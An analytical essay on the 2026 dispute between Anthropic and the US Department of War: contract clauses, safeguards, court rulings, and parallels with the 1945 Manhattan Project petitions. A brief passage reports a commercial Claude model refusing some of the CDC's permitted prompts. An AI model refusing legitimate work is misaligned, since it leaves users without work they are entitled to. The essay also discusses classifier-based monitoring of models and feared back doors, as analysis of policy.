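Anthropic set out its conditions in a usage policy, which the contractors that supplied its models to the department had accepted. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, and the department had used a special version called Claude Gov since March 2025. By January 2026 the usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

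OpenAI published the main clauses of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February, and added two more on 2 March. Google has not published its contract, so its column below is based on press reports from April.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | The model will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | The military "should not" use the model for them without appropriate human oversight |
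| Surveillance | Prohibits mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance | The military "should not" use the model for mass domestic surveillance |
| Who judges a doubtful use | The two parties, and a court if they disagree | Mostly the department, because the limits follow the law and its own policy | The department; Google has no veto over lawful operations |
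| What the company can see | None of the military's requests | Whatever passes through the safeguards it runs | Unknown to the public |

An "any lawful use" clause leaves open who decides what is lawful. On a classified network, the department's own lawyers usually decide, and a citizen whose records the model had searched wouldn't know to go to court. The lawyers could be wrong for years before a judge found out. Anthropic's prohibitions avoid this problem, because mass surveillance of Americans would violate them even if every search were legal. But the word "mass" is a different weakness, because domestic mass surveillance is not a standard term in American law, as the blogger thezvi points out in *A Tale of Three Contracts*.

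OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. The main such rule is Directive 3000.09, and where it allows a weapon to attack without a person's approval, the clause prohibits nothing. The clause also covers only models that direct a weapon "independently," which arguably excludes a model that picks targets for a second program that steers the drone.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this, because the sentence about testing weapons gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control mentions department policy without a date. According to thezvi, almost all the lawyers who commented thought OpenAI was wrong to say that the contract fixed the current laws in place. This may soon matter, because an update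 to the directive is due.

The promise that the military will not "intentionally" use the model for domestic surveillance does not cover accidental surveillance, even when it is predictable. An analyst who searches a foreign suspect's messages and also collects thousands of replies from Americans has not intentionally surveilled Americans. Anthropic had warned the department about a similar case, in which Claude collects more about Americans than its user intended.

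The clauses of 2 March also cover personal data that the government buys from commercial brokers. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army whom thezvi quotes, says this restriction goes beyond current law. He then described how a department lawyer might get around it. "Surveillance" has a technical meaning in foreign intelligence law, roughly the interception of communications, so the lawyer would argue that searching purchased location data is not surveillance. The lawyer would also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply following somebody over time, so a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and booked a trip to New York would be neither. Carson also noticed that the department only "understands" the limit to prohibit these things.

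Carson did not predict that the department would argue this way, and he thought the new wording would be an improvement if the department applied it in good faith. But a supplier most needs a written limit when its customer is not acting in good faith.

Google's reported wording is the weakest of the three. Under federal purchasing rules, "shall" has long meant an order, and "should" an expected course that officials may depart from when it doesn't suit the circumstances. Those rules may not govern a prototype agreement, but a lawyer would probably read the words the same way. Since Google has no veto, "should not" expresses only a shared hope about what the military will do.

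### One request under three contracts

Suppose an intelligence officer gives a model drone footage and intercepted calls and asks it to rank fifty buildings for air strikes, and a colonel will approve or reject each one. All three contracts allow this, so an engineer who objects to ranking targets can't rely on any of them to prevent it. Because a person decides on each strike, this isn't autonomous warfare under Anthropic's terms. The colonel also provides whatever human control OpenAI's terms require and the oversight that Google's reportedly call for.

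Suppose next that the colonel spends forty-five seconds on each building on the list. Anthropic could argue that approval this fast is a formality and that the warfare is autonomous in practice, but it would have no way of knowing how long he took. OpenAI's safeguards might record the request, but not what the colonel did with the answer, unless one of the company's cleared engineers was present. Google would have to persuade the department that the department's own oversight was inadequate.

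Finally, suppose the army removes the colonel and sends the ranked list straight to a group of armed drones. Anthropic's terms plainly forbid this. Under OpenAI's wording, the answer depends on whether officials have approved the weapon under the directive, because after approval there may be no policy requiring a person to choose the targets. Under Google's terms, the military should not do it without appropriate oversight, which the commander who launched the drones could claim to provide.

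### Enforcement by software and staff

OpenAI relies mainly on safeguards other than the wording of its contract. The company says that it runs the model only in the cloud, on servers where its own safeguards operate, and does not install it on "edge" devices such as drones. These safeguards include classifiers, smaller programs that check requests and answers for forbidden uses, and OpenAI can update them. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances monitor the system. If the department broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract. It claims that these measures protect its red lines better than Anthropic's original contract did, because other labs had relied mainly on usage policies.

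The court record partly supports this comparison. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce its policy by technical means. A monitor in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. thezvi writes instead that Claude Gov had outside classifiers that could refuse requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor what users asked. The court's version is more likely to be right, because thezvi relied partly on private sources and the government had good reason to dispute Anthropic's sworn evidence if it was false.

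Critics question how much OpenAI's safeguards can prevent. Keeping the model off the drone prevents autonomous weapons that must keep working after the enemy jams their radio, but a model in the cloud can still choose targets before the drone takes off. thezvi reports that Anthropic thought the cloud restriction made no difference, because the military would run such a model in the cloud anyway.

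A legal objection is more serious. According to thezvi, Anthropic and the department both cared so much about the wording because they believed that a supplier that agreed to all lawful uses could not then build safeguards that refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. He doesn't endorse this reading, and OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safeguards. If the reading is right, the safeguards can block only what the contract already forbids, so they have the same gaps as its wording. A classifier would also have trouble detecting domestic surveillance, since a search of purchased phone records looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans.

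OpenAI negotiated the deal between a Wednesday and a Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said both that OpenAI should not decide what the law allows and that it would refuse unconstitutional orders. thezvi could not reconcile the two statements and concluded that the deal depends mainly on trust, which seems fair. The safeguards give OpenAI a chance to notice abuse, which Anthropic never had, but OpenAI has not said what it would do if the department told it to remove a safeguard.

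### From the memo to the designation

The dispute between Anthropic and the department began in autumn 2025 over GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial models. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering.

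Amodei argued partly on technical grounds, saying that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that Congress never considered when it wrote the existing laws. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made the demand general with a memo ordering officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The order appeared under a heading that favored "Hard-Nosed Realism" over "Utopian Idealism". According to an Effective Altruism Forum essay that quotes the memo, *When the court said Orwellian*, Hegseth also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints" and thought moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do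 what their makers intend.

Anthropic and the department still came fairly close to a deal. According to thezvi, they had probably found acceptable wording on autonomous weapons. One remaining problem was that the department promised human oversight and the ability to switch the system off "as appropriate", and Anthropic's lawyers saw that phrase as a loophole. Late in the talks, Anthropic offered to allow some work under the foreign intelligence law if Claude did not have to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans, but the department insisted on that analysis. If this account is right, the talks failed mainly over surveillance, not weapons.

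Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

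Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone doing business with the military to have "any commercial activity" with the company.

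The formal determination followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, two days after signing a memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The talks ended that afternoon or soon after, and the company sued in two courts on 9 March.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth's public reason was that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He said that the commander-in-chief and the American people, not technology executives, should decide how the armed forces fight. Michael gave the security reasons in a four-page memo of 2 March, which served as the basis for the designation.

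He argued first that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He added that a model can "drift", or get worse, as its developer introduces new data. In his view, the department would be relying on a "black box" that a hostile company controlled and that might contain hidden biases or back doors.

In the rest of the memo, Michael explained why the department no longer trusted Anthropic. He wrote that the risk grew when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. Anthropic probably meant this as flexibility, but an officer under missile attack would not see having to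 call the company that way.

Michael also accused the company of using the talks for publicity and of becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lastly, he objected that one of its leaders had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, a use he said the contract clearly permitted. Anthropic described the episode as a misunderstanding, and press reports in the court record connect the episode with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. Michael was still unsure whether Anthropic might one day make its software stop working.

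The technical reasons are weak. Lin found that a deployed Claude model does not change, that Anthropic can't view it, alter it or shut it down, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. In court, the government stopped relying on its back-door argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

A 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave the department a better argument. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Nobody had intended the refusals, and an army can't risk them in combat. But that is a reason to test any company's model and keep a second supplier.

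Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of essential software leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on if it reserves control over lawful uses. That is a sound reason for not buying from Anthropic. The two courts had to decide whether it also justified labelling the company a security risk.

### Two courts and two statutes

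Hegseth had used two laws. The older one, section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly, and Congress let only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hear challenges under it. Anthropic therefore brought one case in California and the other in Washington.

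In the California case, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures against Anthropic in March, and on 27 August she struck down the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the president's order to agencies. She ruled that the company did not fit the statute's definition. The department had also admitted procedural errors, and its records did not show what milder measures it had considered. She found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing and had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its opinions.

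Lin's evidence of punishment was mostly the government's own behaviour. Hegseth called Anthropic a threat days after threatening to force it to keep supplying the military. Michael went on negotiating after the designation. By April officials were discussing Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, with the company, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using the model. Lin thought that nobody who feared sabotage would have done these things. She accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

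The D.C. Circuit had already been more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the government.

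Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The 2018 law covers a risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority used the dictionary meanings of both words, reading "manipulate" as to arrange or control skilfully and "deny" as to refuse to allow. Neither requires a bad motive, and Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic controls how Claude behaves and refuses to allow certain uses.

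Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority responded to the point about the missing kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department can't keep using models "trapped in amber". The judges accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of checking every contractor's use of Claude. They held that any failure to warn Anthropic first did no harm, because the company had since made its case to the department and lost. They also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

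Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she thought "manipulate" should likewise mean deliberate and deceptive harm. An open refusal in a contract is not deceptive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) takes her side and warns that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign spies into a way to pressure contractors. CCIA, a technology trade group, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

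Henderson's reading is better. If refusing a use makes a supplier a manipulator, then nearly every software licence with restrictions creates a supply-chain risk, and the words about sabotage and malice add almost nothing. Katsas's argument about training also applies to every supplier, since they all retrain their models. The department might well find a refusal trained into a new version of Claude during testing, before any soldier depended on it.

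Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations under separate laws. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower section 3252, which requires the government to point to an adversary. In practice, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the ban on all dealings with Anthropic has no legal force.

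The free-speech findings are harder to reconcile, since the two courts gave different explanations for decisions the same man made within a few days. Some of the difference comes from what each court was reviewing. Hegseth's ultimatum on 24 February tied the designation to a contract term, which supports Katsas's reading. But a dispute over a contract term can't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its payroll. Lin was also reviewing that wider ban, which looks much more like punishment.

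Oddly, the appeals ruling leaves suppliers that set conditions most exposed to designation when their limits actually work. Anthropic could rely only on its contract and couldn't alter a deployed model, while OpenAI runs its own safeguards on the department's requests and can update them at any time. By the majority's definition, OpenAI is therefore better able than Anthropic ever was to "manipulate" its product so as to "deny" a function. The department seems content with OpenAI for now, and designation is the secretary's decision. But Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

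### The cost, and what came after

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Much of that figure must reflect customers' caution, because the designation's legal reach is narrower. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that government lawyers told Lin the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude on work for other customers. Contractors may give it up anyway, and lawyers in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that they consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether. Anthropic nevertheless went public in November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever, but a smaller company might not have survived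 the uncertainty.

The department replaced Claude faster than its earlier dependence would suggest. Michael told reporters that by 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, and that it expected to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven, the targeting and intelligence system that Palantir now runs, had moved months earlier. Michael said that users there preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He is not a neutral judge, but his conclusion that the department should never have depended on a single model is sensible.

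That lesson weakens every supplier's conditions, because Anthropic's red lines had some force only while Claude was the sole frontier model on the classified networks and withdrawing it would have hurt the army. The labs might have insisted on common terms, and OpenAI did ask the department to offer OpenAI's terms to all of them. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk. But according to thezvi, OpenAI believed that antitrust law barred it from sharing information with Anthropic during the talks, so each company bargained without knowing what the other had refused.

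On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. A victory would remove the label but not bring back the contract, because even Judge Lin held that the department may buy AI from whomever it likes.

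## Arguments over whether scientists should set limits on their government

The judges in the Anthropic cases did not have to decide whether a supplier, or the scientists who work for it, should try to limit how a government uses their work. Opponents of such limits usually argue that elected governments should decide on the use of force, that refusal helps rivals, or that somebody else will do the work anyway. Supporters usually argue that makers share responsibility for their inventions and know best where those inventions fail. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had much the same dispute in the summer of 1945, and most of the documents survive.

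### The Chicago scientists in 1945

By the spring of 1945 the project's laboratory at the University of Chicago had finished most of its work on the bomb, and some of its scientists began to worry about how the Army would use it. James Franck, a German refugee with a Nobel Prize, chaired a committee of seven that included Leo Szilard. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated 11 June, advised against a surprise attack on Japan. The committee expected such an attack to start an arms race and to make other countries distrust any American offer to control the weapon. They wanted the government to show the bomb to its allies first, in a desert or on a barren island. If the allies and the American public then approved, the government could still use the bomb on Japan.

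They did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on policy. But they called themselves a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger that the rest of mankind didn't, and they thought this gave them a duty to warn.

Franck took the report to Washington the next day. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, falsely told him that Stimson was away. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. It is unclear whether Stimson read the report, but Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, lists a memo of 26 June in which an assistant summarised its arguments for him. The memo probably came too late, because the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, had recommended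 on 1 June that the Army use it without warning and had confirmed this on 21 June.

Between those dates Stimson's office consulted a panel of four physicists: Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer. On 16 June Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons*, wrote that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in atomic energy and no special competence in political, social or military problems. They also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power*, point out that the panel judged a demonstration by whether it would end the war, while Franck's committee had wanted one to make arms control possible. The panel mentioned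 the fear that using the bomb would weaken the country's position in later negotiations, but it leaned towards colleagues who expected military use to improve international prospects and who cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon.

Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman. In the 3 July draft (Szilard, 1945, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*), he asked Truman to rule out using the bomb in the present phase of the war, and 59 people at Chicago signed. He softened it to win more support. In the final version (Szilard, 1945, *A Petition to the President of the United States*), he and 69 others accepted that the United States might have to use the bomb if it published its surrender terms and Japan refused them. They asked Truman to "exercise your power as Commander-in-Chief", so they too left the decision to him.

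Truman never saw Szilard's petition. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces it from Szilard to Compton, then to an Army officer, then to General Groves, who kept it until August. Stimson's assistant filed it. The Army also stopped people from circulating the petition at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee, saying it revealed the existence of a usable bomb. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to collect signatures, telling him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Oppenheimer had signed the panel's advice to Stimson only weeks before. He seems to have thought that scientists could give officials political advice when asked, but should not press it on them.

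Compton also had the Chicago scientists polled. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he approached.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
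| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese present, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Make no military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

In a July 1945 poll of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, only 13% ruled out military use of the atomic bomb. The largest group chose a "military demonstration in Japan", but that could mean bombing an empty forest, a naval base or a city, so both supporters and opponents of bombing a city could have claimed those voters.

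### Democratic authority

In February 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the administration's argument that Congress passes bills, the president signs them, agencies write the rules and people comply. He told reporters that letting one company add its own policies on top "is not democratic" (Breaking Defense, 2026). In April Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, 2026). Both men assume that elected officials have the right to decide how the armed forces fight, that a supplier's limits take away part of that right, and that a good citizen would therefore sell without limits.

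One objection to the claim about elected officials is that Congress never voted for "any lawful use". Hegseth imposed it by memo, and a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) called his threats against Anthropic a "chilling abuse of government power". Officials can reply that voters chose the president who appointed Hegseth, while nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They are right that gaps in the law are a reason for Congress to act and don't give a company the last word. The objection was stronger in 1945, when voters and most of Congress didn't know the bomb existed. In a letter accompanying his petition, Szilard argued that this ignorance increased the scientists' responsibility, because only people on the project could form an opinion (*Szilard petition, cover letter*, 1945).

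It is harder to show that a supplier's limits reduce the government's authority. When Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, he said it was "the Department's prerogative to select contractors most aligned with their vision" (Fortune, 2026). Similarly, a shipyard that refuses to build landing craft doesn't take over the admiral's decision about where to land. According to Semafor, officials answer that the Pentagon should decide how to use a model, as it does with any other weapon it buys. But arms makers have long chosen which weapons to make.

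Declining a request becomes more like commanding when a commander already depends on the product. Michael has said that after the raid that captured Venezuela's president, he was alarmed that software might refuse a request in the next such operation and leave troops at risk (Fortune, 2026). This risk is a good reason to forbid hidden refusals and sudden withdrawals, but a weaker reason to forbid limits that a supplier states before the sale, since the department can plan around them or buy elsewhere.

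Even if officials have the sole right to decide on the use of force, nobody has a general duty to sell to them. A government that needs to compel supply can use a law such as the Defense Production Act and defend that decision in court. The argument from democratic authority is therefore compatible with both refusing to sell and selling with conditions, though it gives no reason to do either. It is also a weaker objection to a company that sells the military nothing than to one that sells with conditions, because a company that sells nothing has no say in any operation.

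Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, think the greater threat to democratic control is that the military rents its AI. Taxpayers paid to develop the Maven targeting system, but Palantir owns it and licenses it back. A supplier that accepts every lawful use can still influence which buildings appear on a target list through its software design. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee such systems, especially the data behind them, though they accept that this would cost more at first. Rebuilding that ability would also do more for Michael's stated aim than removing a supplier's written limits, because officials can read those limits, while the influence of software design is harder to see.

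### Rivalry

Defence officials also argue that refusal helps adversaries. In September 2026, the Pentagon's top AI officer said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" in response to calls to slow AI development (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Lab leaders largely agree. Amodei opened his refusal of 26 February by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat autocratic adversaries (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). OpenAI's first stated reason for making a deal was that potential adversaries are increasingly using AI.

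This argument is strongest if rivals will go ahead whatever we do. The Soviet Union did so with germ weapons after Nixon gave them up. Franck's committee thought how the United States used its bomb would affect how hard others tried to build one. It predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration. If there was no hope of international control, it wanted to postpone even a demonstration, so that the United States could extend its lead while others were still guessing.

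The Franck Report of June 1945 correctly estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the first Soviet test came four years later. But it was too hopeful in expecting that, if the United States held back from using the bomb, other countries would have to guess whether one could work. Spies had already told Moscow a great deal about it. Stalin did give his own project much higher priority after Hiroshima, so American conduct had some effect on the arms race, though it probably could not have prevented one.

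How much a scientist's refusal weakens their own country depends on how the military would use the system. A military without good translation or intelligence software would be worse off. Bulk searches of purchased data about Americans would do little to stop a Chinese fleet, although officials could reply that foreign agents also operate inside the United States. An autonomous weapon that often hits the wrong vehicle isn't an advantage either.

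A missile attack is the hardest case for a supplier that sets conditions on military use, because nobody can negotiate an exception in the few minutes before a missile lands. In December 2025 Michael asked Amodei to suppose that hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and that Anthropic's models could help stop them, and the answer outraged him (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). But few critics of autonomous weapons object to missile defence, and a supplier can exempt it when drafting the contract, as Alex Turner did in the terms he proposed to Google. He argues that even someone who fully accepts the danger from China can supply the military for most uses and still rule out a few.

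Someone could accept that a limit would weaken the country and still support it. Amodei's company regards mass surveillance of Americans as a violation of fundamental rights, and a country that watched all its citizens to protect itself would have lost some of what it was defending. Officials can answer that losing a war would harm those citizens far more. The strength of that answer depends on how likely defeat is, and estimates of that can change quickly. Franck's committee wrote that fear of a German bomb was the main reason for building the American one so fast. When the committee wrote this, Germany had already surrendered, but most of the project's scientists were still at work.

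The rivalry argument counts against refusing all military work, unless one thinks it doesn't matter which side wins. It is compatible with setting conditions on that work that hinder the military only slightly.

### Replaceability

Many people in weapons work have told themselves that someone else would do it if they didn't, and there is evidence for this in AI. Palantir took over the Maven contract when Google left, and by Michael's account other companies' models had replaced Claude in most classified work by September 2026. Toh and Mullins wrote in October that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. But at least two of the reports they cite about units struggling to give up Claude date from March, so Michael's account is probably more reliable, even though he has an interest in it. However, he has also vowed to use export controls and other executive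 powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). He would have less need for such threats if the government could easily replace any lab.

The argument that someone else will do the work if a researcher refuses depends on the replacement doing it as well, or more recklessly. If the replacement is slower or less able, refusing delays the work. A firm that expects its successor to be more reckless has some reason to stay, provided it can show what it prevents by staying.

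The philosopher Bernard Williams questioned whether only the difference one makes should count. In a well-known example from 1973, he imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family, who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a keener man who will push the research along faster. If only consequences count, George should take the job. Williams thought this left out the importance of George himself doing the work. Critics can reply that George's refusal does nothing for the people the weapons kill, which is a serious objection if one zealous chemist really would speed up the research.

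The argument that refusing military work is futile because another supplier will do it can become true because suppliers believe it. Google's managers could point to OpenAI and xAI, and the next lab can point to Google. If every supplier waits for another to refuse first, each will be right that refusing alone is futile. This gives suppliers a reason to act together, but it doesn't show that the work is acceptable.

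Companies often argue both that another lab would replace them if they refused and that refusing would weaken the country against its rivals. These arguments conflict, because refusing doesn't weaken the country if another lab will supply an equally good model next month. A company whose refusal would weaken the country is hard to replace, which gives it some leverage to set conditions. A manager could still claim that the gap would last only a few months but would be dangerous. That is possible during a war, but she would have to argue for it specifically.

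A scientist's replaceability is not a reason to refuse work or to set conditions on it. It had little bearing on the Chicago scientists, because by July 1945 the first bombs were almost ready and the scientists could not have stopped them by withholding their labour.

### Complicity

When Szilard sent his petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, he suggested that staying silent would make them complicit. Many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, he wrote, although a German who protested would have risked his life. The scientists risked only the displeasure of the people running the project. He slightly underestimated the risk. The Army later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and many of the lists recorded when people had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, infers that officials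 used the lists for retaliation.

Teller disagreed with Szilard about scientists' responsibilities for a weapon they had made. In a letter of 2 July, printed in Wellerstein's *Martian perspectives* (2012), he wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience. But he argued that the accident of having worked out "this dreadful thing" gave the physicists no special voice in its use. He thought their duty was to end the secrecy and let the people decide, and that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince everyone that the next war would be fatal.

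An argument from complicity starts from the claim that makers can foresee how their work will be used. The Chicago scientists could, but an engineer who improves a general-purpose model may have no idea what the military will use it for. But if her employer has agreed to every lawful use, it knows the range of possible uses, and not knowing the specific ones is a poor excuse if it gave up the right to find out.

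The next claim is that makers who foresee a use of their work are partly responsible for it. Defenders of military work object that the responsibility lies with the commander who decides to use it. But the commander's responsibility doesn't rule out the maker's. Michael himself said in June that AI companies are responsible for safeguarding their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He evidently thinks that makers are responsible for foreseeable misuse by criminals and foreign states. To exempt the American military, he has to argue that it is accountable to elected officials, so this part of his case depends on the argument from democratic authority.

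Sharing responsibility for a use is a good reason to stay out of it, but less clearly a reason to stay in and direct the customer, which was the sound part of Teller's letter. Complicity is therefore the only one of the four arguments that can support refusing everything, and it does so for two kinds of people. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind, opposes helping any military to kill. The Google employees who asked their chief executive in April to reject all classified work didn't necessarily share that view, but thought the company could never know which uses it was supporting. For somebody who thinks most military work is legitimate and can tell the uses apart, complicity supports refusing only the bad ones, which in a contract means setting conditions.

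### Competence

Amodei's case against autonomous weapons relies mostly on what his company knows about its product. He told CBS News that Anthropic didn't want to sell something unreliable that could get American troops or innocent people killed. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) refers only to "today's frontier AI models", so the objection could lapse once models are good enough.

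The military knows more than a model's maker about jammed radios, smoke and an enemy who adapts. Companies also have interests that may distort what they report. But a supplier gives up sales when it calls its own model unfit for a use, as Anthropic did, so such an admission deserves more trust than a promise that the product is safe. Michael could fairly reply that Anthropic also gained publicity and goodwill from its stand.

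The more difficult objection is that a maker who knows about a fault is entitled to warn the customer, not to forbid the use. An army may choose to use a weapon that fails one time in twenty if the alternative is worse. That seems right when only the army's own soldiers are at risk and they understand the risk, but civilians near the target have no part in the decision. The Pentagon answers that its policies already restrict autonomous weapons, and Michael added that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing" (CBS News, *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*). If the policies are as firm as he suggests, a matching clause in the contract would add little except the company's right to complain of a breach.

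AI developers' technical expertise can justify conditions on how a government uses their systems, but only while the systems have the faults that those conditions address. It can't justify a permanent ban on surveillance, because surveillance does more harm as models improve. Developers may know better than most people what a model can infer from someone's location records, but they have no special knowledge of which rights people ought to have. Anthropic recognised this to some extent, since it defended its limit on surveillance on the grounds of rights, not reliability.

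The physicists of 1945 could have made better use of their expertise. When Oppenheimer's panel wrote that it could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war, it combined a judgment about physics with a guess about the Japanese government. Von Hippel and Yoshida have since calculated that a night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness in about eight seconds, so few officials would have seen it, and it would have left no lasting evidence. A bomb on a forested mountain within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have been visible from the city and would have flattened trees across an area three kilometres wide. They think this might have influenced Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of two distant cities did.

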